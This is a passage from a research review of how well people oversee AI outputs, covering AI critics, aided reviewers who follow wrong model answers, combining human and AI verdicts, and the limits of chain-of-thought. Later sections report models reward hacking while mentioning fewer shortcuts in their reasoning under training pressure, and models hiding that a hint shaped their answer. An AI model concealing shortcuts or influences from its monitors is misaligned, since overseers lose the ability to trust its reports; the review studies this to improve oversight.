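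Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether people who never saw the model's answer also moved towards the wrong one. In the meantime, reviewers should start by checking the claim that distinguishes the two options. For the Lojban question, looking up *klaku* and *krixa* is more useful than confirming the rest of the sentence.

Participants in both studies recorded their own estimate before seeing the model's answer, so that precaution is evidently not enough. Reviewers may also be able to guess what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares its developer's goals. The model's general competence and the institution's hopes for a good result could influence that person before the assessment begins.

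### A more encouraging result from 2022

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found that people working with an unreliable model could clearly outperform it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. Participants answered four-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. They had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they couldn't read the whole story.

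| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants described some sensible methods. On MMLU, they asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, or presented each option as a separate true-or-false question. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. Bowman and colleagues took the results as an encouraging sign that researchers could study this kind of supervision with the models available at the time.

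Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations on MMLU were associated with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The pattern was the same in a second dataset, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simple rule could explain some of the gain: participants answer the question themselves if they know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's answer.

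A rough calculation shows what score that rule could produce. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, they will score 43% + 0.57 × 57.2%, or about 76%. The actual result was 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the actual result.

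The match on MMLU doesn't prove that people followed the rule. The calculation assumes that they can always tell when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can. If the model tended to fail on the same questions as people did, following the rule would improve accuracy less, and careful questioning would have to explain more of the improvement. Long conversations may also have helped with hard questions that people still often got wrong. But the calculation shows that people could have beaten the model by this much without being able to judge its reasoning.

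The gain from the rule comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the model can't. On MMLU, the gain is 43% × 42.8%, or about 18 percentage points. If a newer model correctly answered 95% of the questions people knew, the gain would fall to about two points, and at 100% it would disappear.

The QuALITY result is harder to explain away. Accuracy there was unrelated to the number of messages, and participants could check the model's quotations against the story. A reviewer with access to the source can check the model's claims against it without already knowing the answer.

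Bowman and colleagues also acknowledged limits of their experiment. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real supervision. They used only four people for each task, after removing one from each group who scored far higher than the others without help. When using the model, participants had an average confidence close to their accuracy, at 80% on MMLU and 75% on QuALITY. But when the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

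### When the code looks fine

A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, which is a better check than most of these participants had. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use this check. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, its code had a *silent* defect and passed those tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

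Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The team used logs and messages to work out how far participants got with each defect.

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
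| Made only general further checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had therefore done some extra checking. General checks included rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. General checks might miss this, but a test with a £40 charge and a £40 refund would reveal it, because the program would return £40 instead of zero.

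Nine of the 12 people who saw the refund defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in a scheduling program that merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

People who missed a defect were usually confident that their solution met all the requirements, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair. Neither eye movements nor physiological signals such as heart rate reliably indicated whether someone would succeed.

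After three tasks, participants saw how they had done. In the second half, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice and learning that the tasks contained traps could each explain some of this improvement. Average confidence hardly changed.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from just six people.

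### Confidence, accuracy and payment

A larger experiment with programmers found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers rules that a model had written to describe what a piece of code should do. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct rules but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 62%. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect rules. Some rules came with an explanatory comment. Poor comments made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99), and less accurate than good comments did.

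People can be overconfident even without help from an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions and averaged 64% confidence but only 47% accuracy. However, the researchers designed the questions to produce low accuracy, which makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on a typical set.

Wrong advice from an AI can raise confidence much further. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, only some could ask the AI. Some earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

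| | Correct | "I don't know" | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 38% |
| AI, no payment | 10% | 1% | 76% |
| AI, payment | 17% | 2% | 74% |

With payment, people asked the AI slightly less often and gave more correct answers. In two further experiments, payment raised the accuracy of people with AI advice from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%, but people without the AI still did much better in every experiment. At the rates in the table, people with the AI lost an average of about six cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by saying they didn't know.

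People had no particular reason to expect an AI that was almost always wrong, so following its advice was less foolish than it looks from the results. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they did not test advice that was usually right.

In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 people across three experiments solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the chatbot would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Using it also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and gave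 them feedback on each problem, but the chatbot's wrong answers still reduced their accuracy.

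## Reviewers who get help from an AI

A model can act as a critic, looking for faults in another model's work and leaving the verdict to a person. In two early experiments at OpenAI, critics helped people spot more flaws. Later experiments with other kinds of help showed that people may do better on the questions the model answers correctly but worse on the ones it gets wrong, a problem that average accuracy can hide.

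### Early experiments with AI critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. For example, one summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

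Reviewers with AI help wrote about 50% more critiques. Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, though critiques of major flaws increased too. Some of the extra critiques could have been wrong, so the team also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help.

Reviewers found more flaws with the critic's help, but their critiques were no more reliable. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones. With help, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and at those rates invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

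In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on Python programs. One program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's address started with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir-private". CriticGPT pointed out the problem.

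The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. Some started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their reviews covered the serious bugs more fully than reviews by people working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial things more often than people did. Reviewers who used it fell in between, so they must have removed some of its bad comments and let others through. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but contained more false or trivial complaints. They don't know which balance between the two is best for training a model.

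The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% seems to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some of the second raters may also have believed an incorrect critique.

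Judges in the Open Proof Corpus likewise said that a model's list of possible problems made them more accurate. But better overall results don't show how reviewers do on the flaws the model misses. A reviewer who is given a list may stop looking for anything else.

### Accuracy where the model is wrong

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. They recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Others tested factual knowledge, knowledge of other cultures, or reasoning.

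Three people answered each question alone, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of help, for a total of 35,613 judgements. Each group's verdict was its most common answer.

For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The team showed the answers in random order and hid how confident the model was. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the others blank. Reviewers could change its suggestions, and they reviewed the final answer the model put together.

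The table compares the groups' verdicts with the answers each model gave on its own. The figures for questions the model got right are calculated from the paper's other results.

| | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|
| **Three candidates from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
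| **Subtasks from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got right | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong. People working alone answered 36.7% of those correctly, or 12.7% of all questions. People with three candidates to choose from answered only 20.6% of them correctly, or about 7.1% of all questions. Help therefore lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points through the questions Sonnet got wrong and raised it by 4.8 points through the ones it got right.

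This exchange is a bad one for someone who already has Sonnet's answers, because a person who agrees with Sonnet when it is right adds nothing to its accuracy. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided group would have scored 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, compared with at most about 72.4% using the aided group.

A rough estimate from the table suggests that the subtasks mainly made people agree with the model more often. The estimate assumes that every question had only two possible answers, although many had more, so that disagreeing with Sonnet counts as rejecting its answer. On that assumption, the hit rate would fall from 36.7% to 20.6%, the false-alarm rate from 23.8% to 16.5%, and balanced accuracy from about 56% to 52%. For Gemini's subtasks, balanced accuracy would fall only from 57% to 55.5%.

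### Why reviewers missed the right answer

A list of candidates should help when the model's first choice is wrong and its second is right. On the questions about deception, however, people in that situation chose the correct candidate only 11% of the time, counting only those who picked one from the list. On questions about which of two replies a user had preferred, they did so 16% of the time. The order was random and the confidence scores were hidden, so people weren't simply choosing the top answer or following a number. Sonnet may have argued more convincingly for the answer it favoured. (Arguments for both answers had looked more promising in the earlier study with GPT-3.5.)

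In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The assistant answered "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user then asked for a definitive answer about their gender, the assistant said it had no information. The answer key counts this as deceptive, and all three unaided reviewers agreed.

Sonnet's preferred candidate was that the reply was truthful. Its other candidate was that the reply contradicted the earlier answer, which had implied the user was male. Two of the three reviewers who saw both candidates wrongly chose the first, although the contradiction was described on the screen.

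The subtasks failed for a different reason. They were meant to direct people to the parts of a question where the model had low confidence, but its confidence was rarely low. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. So people mostly checked the model's answers, much as they would have without the subtasks.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also hide a correct answer. For one factual question, three reviewers had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain kind of Danish musician and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini had reached the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the reviewers saw its subtasks instead of its conclusion. Each reviewer started from a different suggested fact and ended up with a different wrong director.

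*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem with an earlier version of the method, whose subtasks gave no improvement on any of three deception datasets. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model might write subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask related to it.

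The harm from wrong help also depends on how wrong it is. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, wrong suggestions made people less accurate at choosing the legal provision. Near misses reduced accuracy the most, and suggestions outside the scope of the case reduced it the least. A good model's mistakes are presumably more often near misses, so people may find them harder to reject.

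### Where help raised accuracy

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one of the eight datasets, a set of 120 questions about bias. These questions draw on laws and medical sources and concern when it is right to treat groups of people differently. The table shows the results on this dataset's test questions next to those for the reasoning dataset.

| | Bias (58 questions) | Reasoning (238 questions) |
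|---|---|---|
| People alone | 37.9% | 39.9% |
| People with three candidates | 69.0% | 41.6% |
| People with subtasks | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| Sonnet alone | 84.5% | 49.2% |
| Gemini alone | 72.4% | 47.1% |

On the bias questions, both models did far better than unaided reviewers, so following them was a good strategy. Even so, people with Sonnet's candidates did much worse than Sonnet alone, and people with Gemini's subtasks only matched Gemini. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because only 13 people answered these questions unaided and a few weak reviewers could have pulled down their score.

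The reasoning dataset is closer to this report's subject, but it covers reasoning in a broad sense, including questions about causes, sarcasm, cartoon captions and what a pronoun refers to. Only 54 of the 238 test questions are logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, the kind of question that most clearly requires a chain of deductions.

Subtasks raised people's accuracy on this dataset by 8.4 points, to about Gemini's level. That could mean people solved more problems, or only that they copied Gemini more often. The three candidates made little difference, and people who saw them did significantly worse than Sonnet alone. Reviewers didn't have to find the faulty step in a trace for any of these questions, so we can't tell from the results how either kind of help affects localisation.

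Help clearly did harm on the factual questions, where the three candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet could search the web when it answered these questions for the comparison, but not when it wrote the candidates. People working alone may have looked the answers up, while those given candidates may have settled for one of them. This is only a guess, because the study did not record who searched.

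The results on robot plans are more worrying for safety. Reviewers' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with three candidates and to 84.9% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans improved. A developer who counted all mistakes equally might miss that people were approving more unsafe plans.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the help caused these changes. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so any advantage of the subtasks over the candidates could be due to the method or to Gemini.

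The advice that people saw could also differ from the answer used to score the model as right or wrong. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web only when producing the scored answer. A person might therefore have followed bad advice on a question where the model was scored as right, which would make the help look worse on those questions.

A fifth of the questions asked which of two replies a user had preferred, and their answer key is open to dispute. In one case, the preferred reply about music and hormones ended with a question about a movie the user had watched. Gemini's subtasks treated the movie as an irrelevant or invented detail, and all three aided reviewers rejected that reply. But the team hadn't shown reviewers the earlier conversation, so they couldn't know whether the movie had come up before.

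I still think the main result is probably right. Accuracy on the questions the models got wrong fell by 16 points with one kind of help and 14 with the other, and wrong advice also hurt performance in the randomised trial with physicians. The exact size of the fall is much less certain.

Xu and colleagues ran a smaller forerunner of this study and found instead that accuracy rose, from 28.4% to 38.3%, when people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second rise wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps help does less harm when the AI has low confidence, since its second answer is then more likely to be worth considering. The test included only 122 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

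### Showing the evidence without the verdict

People might check more carefully if they saw the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Separate groups of reviewers saw different parts of this output.

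The most useful results are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure. When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, reviewers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, so seeing the evidence did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

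When reviewers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they scored 86% where the AI was right. But where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. In this experiment, seeing the reasoning and verdicts together made reviewers rely on the AI too much, despite an on-screen warning that it could be wrong.

One possible reason is anchoring, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as a tendency to agree with an AI's decision if you see it before forming your own. Recording an estimate first was not enough in Recchia's two studies. Evidence may work better because people can check it, and a relevant quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

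The assistant for debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* also points people to evidence, and people who used it were consistently more accurate than the assistant alone. The paper suggests using AI help for tasks where people can check an answer faster than they can produce one. A step in a difficult proof may not be faster to check than to produce.

A better display can also help. *ExCritique* (2026) describes an interactive tool for examining large numbers of AI-written explanations alongside automatic quality scores. In a short, timed task, people found more problematic explanations with it than with a comparison tool. This task is closer to finding flaws in reasoning than fact-checking is, but the help came from the display, not from a critic's comments.

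These 2026 experiments therefore leave a gap in the area where early work on critics looked most promising. To fill it, researchers could give people reasoning traces, about half of them flawed, and randomly assign one of three kinds of critique: a description of the real flaw, an objection to a sound step, or a statement that nothing is wrong. The third kind would be especially useful on flawed traces, because it would show whether a critic that misses a flaw makes people less likely to find it themselves.

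### Combining human and AI verdicts

People and an AI can also judge the same material separately, with a rule for choosing whose verdict to use. This could work if they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took a vote of the human reviewers.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by vote | 80.6% |
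| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw evidence on the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The method worked because the AI's uncertainty was a fairly good sign that it might be wrong. On the 280 sentences where the AI was uncertain, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while people's votes were right 71.3% of the time. People therefore judged only the 15% of sentences where they were more accurate than the AI.

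Practice may partly explain the last two points, because the final group included people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, when reviewers had even more practice, the combination reached 90.3% without any help. Showing reviewers evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Reviewers may therefore need different help as they improve.

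Combining human and AI verdicts has worked less well on more varied tasks. In a study by Xu and colleagues, the combined verdicts scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to establish a difference of that size. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for combining their verdicts could have gained at most 8.9 percentage points.

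Combining human and AI answers could have helped more in the study by Shi and colleagues, since unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. The researchers tried several rules for doing this on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. A rule that used whichever side was more consistent did slightly better overall. With unaided people and Sonnet, it reached 67.9% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

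It is hard to know when to overrule the model. If you pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence will be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 64% for the human groups, whose confidence was measured by how far their members agreed. Shi and colleagues could adjust the confidence scores so that answers with a score of 80% were right closer to 80% of the time, but this didn't necessarily make it easier to pick out the wrong answers from the scores.

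Mistakes the model makes confidently are the hardest to correct. The consistency rule compared how consistent the model's five answers were with how consistent the three human answers were, and it kept the model's answer in a tie. On unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where people would have corrected it, so the rule kept the wrong answer. A team that sends people only the cases where the model is unsure will miss mistakes like these. It should also send them a random sample of the cases where the model is certain, preferably without showing them the model's answer.

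## What a reader cannot learn from the written reasoning

The reviewers in these experiments had to decide whether an argument or an answer was right. People who investigate models often want to know how a model arrived at its answer, and they may not be able to learn that even from written reasoning that contains no errors.

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it combines calculation with stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when someone asks how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and then carrying the 1, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A reviewer should accept that explanation as a valid argument for 95, even though it doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

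### Causes the trace leaves out

Researchers can find out what influenced an answer by changing the prompt. In some experiments Barez and colleagues review, the prompt included a hint such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the hinted answer, and often they would have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

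In one case, the hint for a trigonometry problem was "the answer is 4", and the model invented arithmetic that produced 4. A careful reviewer could catch the bad arithmetic but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. If the hint had been correct, the model might have written a sound derivation with no error for the reviewer to find.

In an earlier experiment with a less obvious cue, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. A reader could not have discovered it from a single explanation, but might have noticed how often the models chose B by looking at 50 answers together.

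Models can also correct a mistake without writing the correction down. Suppose a right triangle has shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the task is to find its perimeter. A model writes that the third side is 16 cm, but later uses the correct length, 13 cm, and gets a perimeter of 30 cm. The written steps would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 cm. A reviewer should flag the 16, but the text doesn't explain where the 13 came from.

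### Guessing which sentence mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. The researchers deleted one sentence before a chosen "target" sentence and had the model write the target again with all the other preceding sentences in place. The model always picked its most likely next word, so any change in the target had to come from the deletion. Another AI model compared the old and new versions, and the researchers kept only clear cases. They checked 200 of that model's judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

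The team built 50 multiple-choice questions from traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had solved 15 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four earlier sentences to choose from. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw the start of the changed version as a hint.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model begins its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". Another option looks like the obvious choice because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it makes no difference because the number is still in the problem.

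Levy and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, all with a university degree and English as their first language. The test took about an hour, and participants could earn bonuses for high scores.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Individual answers | 29.0% |
| Most common answer, all 50 questions | 40% |
| Most common answer, 25 questions where at least half agreed | 40% |

Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or technology made no significant difference, and neither did familiarity with reasoning traces. People spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, and slower responses were no more accurate.

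On the questions with strong agreement, the most common answer was right on 10 of 25, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 59%, so the group's shared answer may have been no better than a guess.

Researchers often treat agreement as a sign that a label is correct. If a team without access to the model used the majority's answers as its answer key, 15 of those 25 labels would be wrong. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, since they would presumably read the text the same way and make the same mistakes.

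People got 37.8% of the DeepSeek-R1 questions right but only 20.9% of the Qwen3 questions, which is worse than guessing. They were probably choosing the sentence that gave the best logical support for the target, which tended to be the wrong answer on the Qwen3 questions.

### Whether sentence influence is the right test

A reviewer can judge whether an argument is sound without knowing which sentence prompted which. In another of the test's problems, Kylar buys 16 glasses priced at $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. The model correctly works out that eight pairs at $8 cost $64, and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the opening words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." When the team deleted them, the model moved on to state the total. Most people thought the question depended on the sentence that calculates the $3 discounted price.

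A reader probably could not have worked that out from the text, and does not need it to check the $64. Every trace printed in the paper starts with "Okay, let", so deleting the opening leaves a text that these models would rarely produce. Some of the measured influence may come from how unusual that text is.

Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the influence of information that appears twice. If a trace gives the price of a glass in two places, the model can still use one when the other is deleted, so neither counts as an influence, even though deleting both would affect the answer.

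The test also measures only the effect on the next sentence. Without "let me break this down step by step", the model might have reached the same number of metres by a slightly different route. Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes would reveal more about why the model gave that answer, as Nwadike and colleagues suggest. Researchers could instead ask people to predict whether the answer will change, using problems hard enough for the model to need written reasoning.

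Levy and colleagues argue that readers who get these dependencies wrong may draw wrong conclusions about how the model works, and this is true of some conclusions. The study is good evidence that people can't see what prompts a model to double-check itself or change direction, which is useful to know when investigating its behaviour. But a reader could still correctly understand that the model priced the glasses in pairs. The experiment didn't test whether people can follow the main steps of a calculation, so it isn't evidence that they can't.

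### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Developers train many models on automatically graded tasks, and a model can sometimes get a high grade without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that returns the expected outputs for the known tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions.

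Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

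| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

By the end, the model was cheating more, and the number of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had roughly quadrupled. But someone who read the traces for talk of shortcuts would have seen much less of it, and would probably have concluded that the model was cheating less. On these figures, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, so the model was probably also discussing the ones it still mentioned more briefly or in less obvious terms.

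A reviewer who relied only on explicit admissions in the model's reasoning could have had a hit rate of 89% at the start, but no more than 64% by the end. Reading more carefully wouldn't have raised that limit. Comparing the solution with the task might have, because a program that only returns stored outputs looks suspicious regardless of the written reasoning.

The run was small and not part of any production model, and the features Google counted are only indirect signs of a shortcut. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, which makes that pressure the most likely cause. Anyone who reports that a model admits to fewer shortcuts than before should say whether its training rewarded or penalised what it wrote in its reasoning.

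The UK's AI Security Institute also found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that OpenAI's model can do this about half the time on tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes.

### When checking the text is enough

Someone who needs a proof can ignore most of this. If every step follows, the theorem is true, whether the model found the proof by searching, remembered it from training or copied it from a hint. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discusses what "reasoning" means in these models, and notes that an OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026. Mathematicians can use that result without settling what "reasoning" means. A proof checker such as Lean checks the steps without any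 information about how the model found them.

A valid proof from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, but most arguments outside mathematics offer no such guarantee. Suppose a model has to choose between two job applicants and recommends Anna because she has more experience. If someone swapped the names on their files, the model might still recommend Anna, now because she has better references. Both reasons could be true, so a reviewer who checked either recommendation against the files would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to swap the names to discover that the model was choosing based on the name.

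Park and colleagues found that people have trouble noticing omissions that researchers plant in explanations. A missing reason is even harder to notice when the recommendation makes sense without it, because nothing in the text looks incomplete.

A correct argument also supports only its own conclusion. If a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a valid derivation, the reviewer can safely use that answer but learns little about how the model will do on the next problem, which may not include a hint. A company that plans to use thousands of answers without reading them needs to know how the model reaches them, or at least to test the model under the conditions in which it will work.

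Barez and colleagues think the written steps are still useful for debugging and for letting experts verify a solution, but that claims about how the model reached its answer need separate tests. Some of these tests require access to the model's internals, while others only require asking the question again with the hint removed, the options reordered or the names swapped.

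## How study design changes the measured result

A hypothetical reviewer catches 70% of flawed reasoning traces and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. Three research teams each test this reviewer on 100 traces. The first team's set contains 90 flawed traces, the second's 50 and the third's 10.

| Flawed traces | Raw accuracy | Share of flags that are right | Raw accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
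| 90 of 100 | 71.5% | 98% | 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 77.5% | 82% | 50% |
| 10 of 100 | 83.5% | 34% | 90% |

The reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 77.5% in all three studies. But the first team would report that the reviewer scores more than 60 points higher than someone who accepts every trace unread, and the third would report that the reviewer scores lower than that person. In the first study, someone who flagged every trace would score 90%.

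As flawed traces become rarer, the reviewer's raw accuracy rises but a smaller share of the flags are correct. If only 10 of 100 traces are flawed, the reviewer flags 7 of them and 13 or 14 of the 90 sound ones, so about two flags in three are false alarms. A company whose model makes few mistakes can expect a similar share of false alarms, even if its reviewers did well in a study with an even mix of flawed and sound traces.

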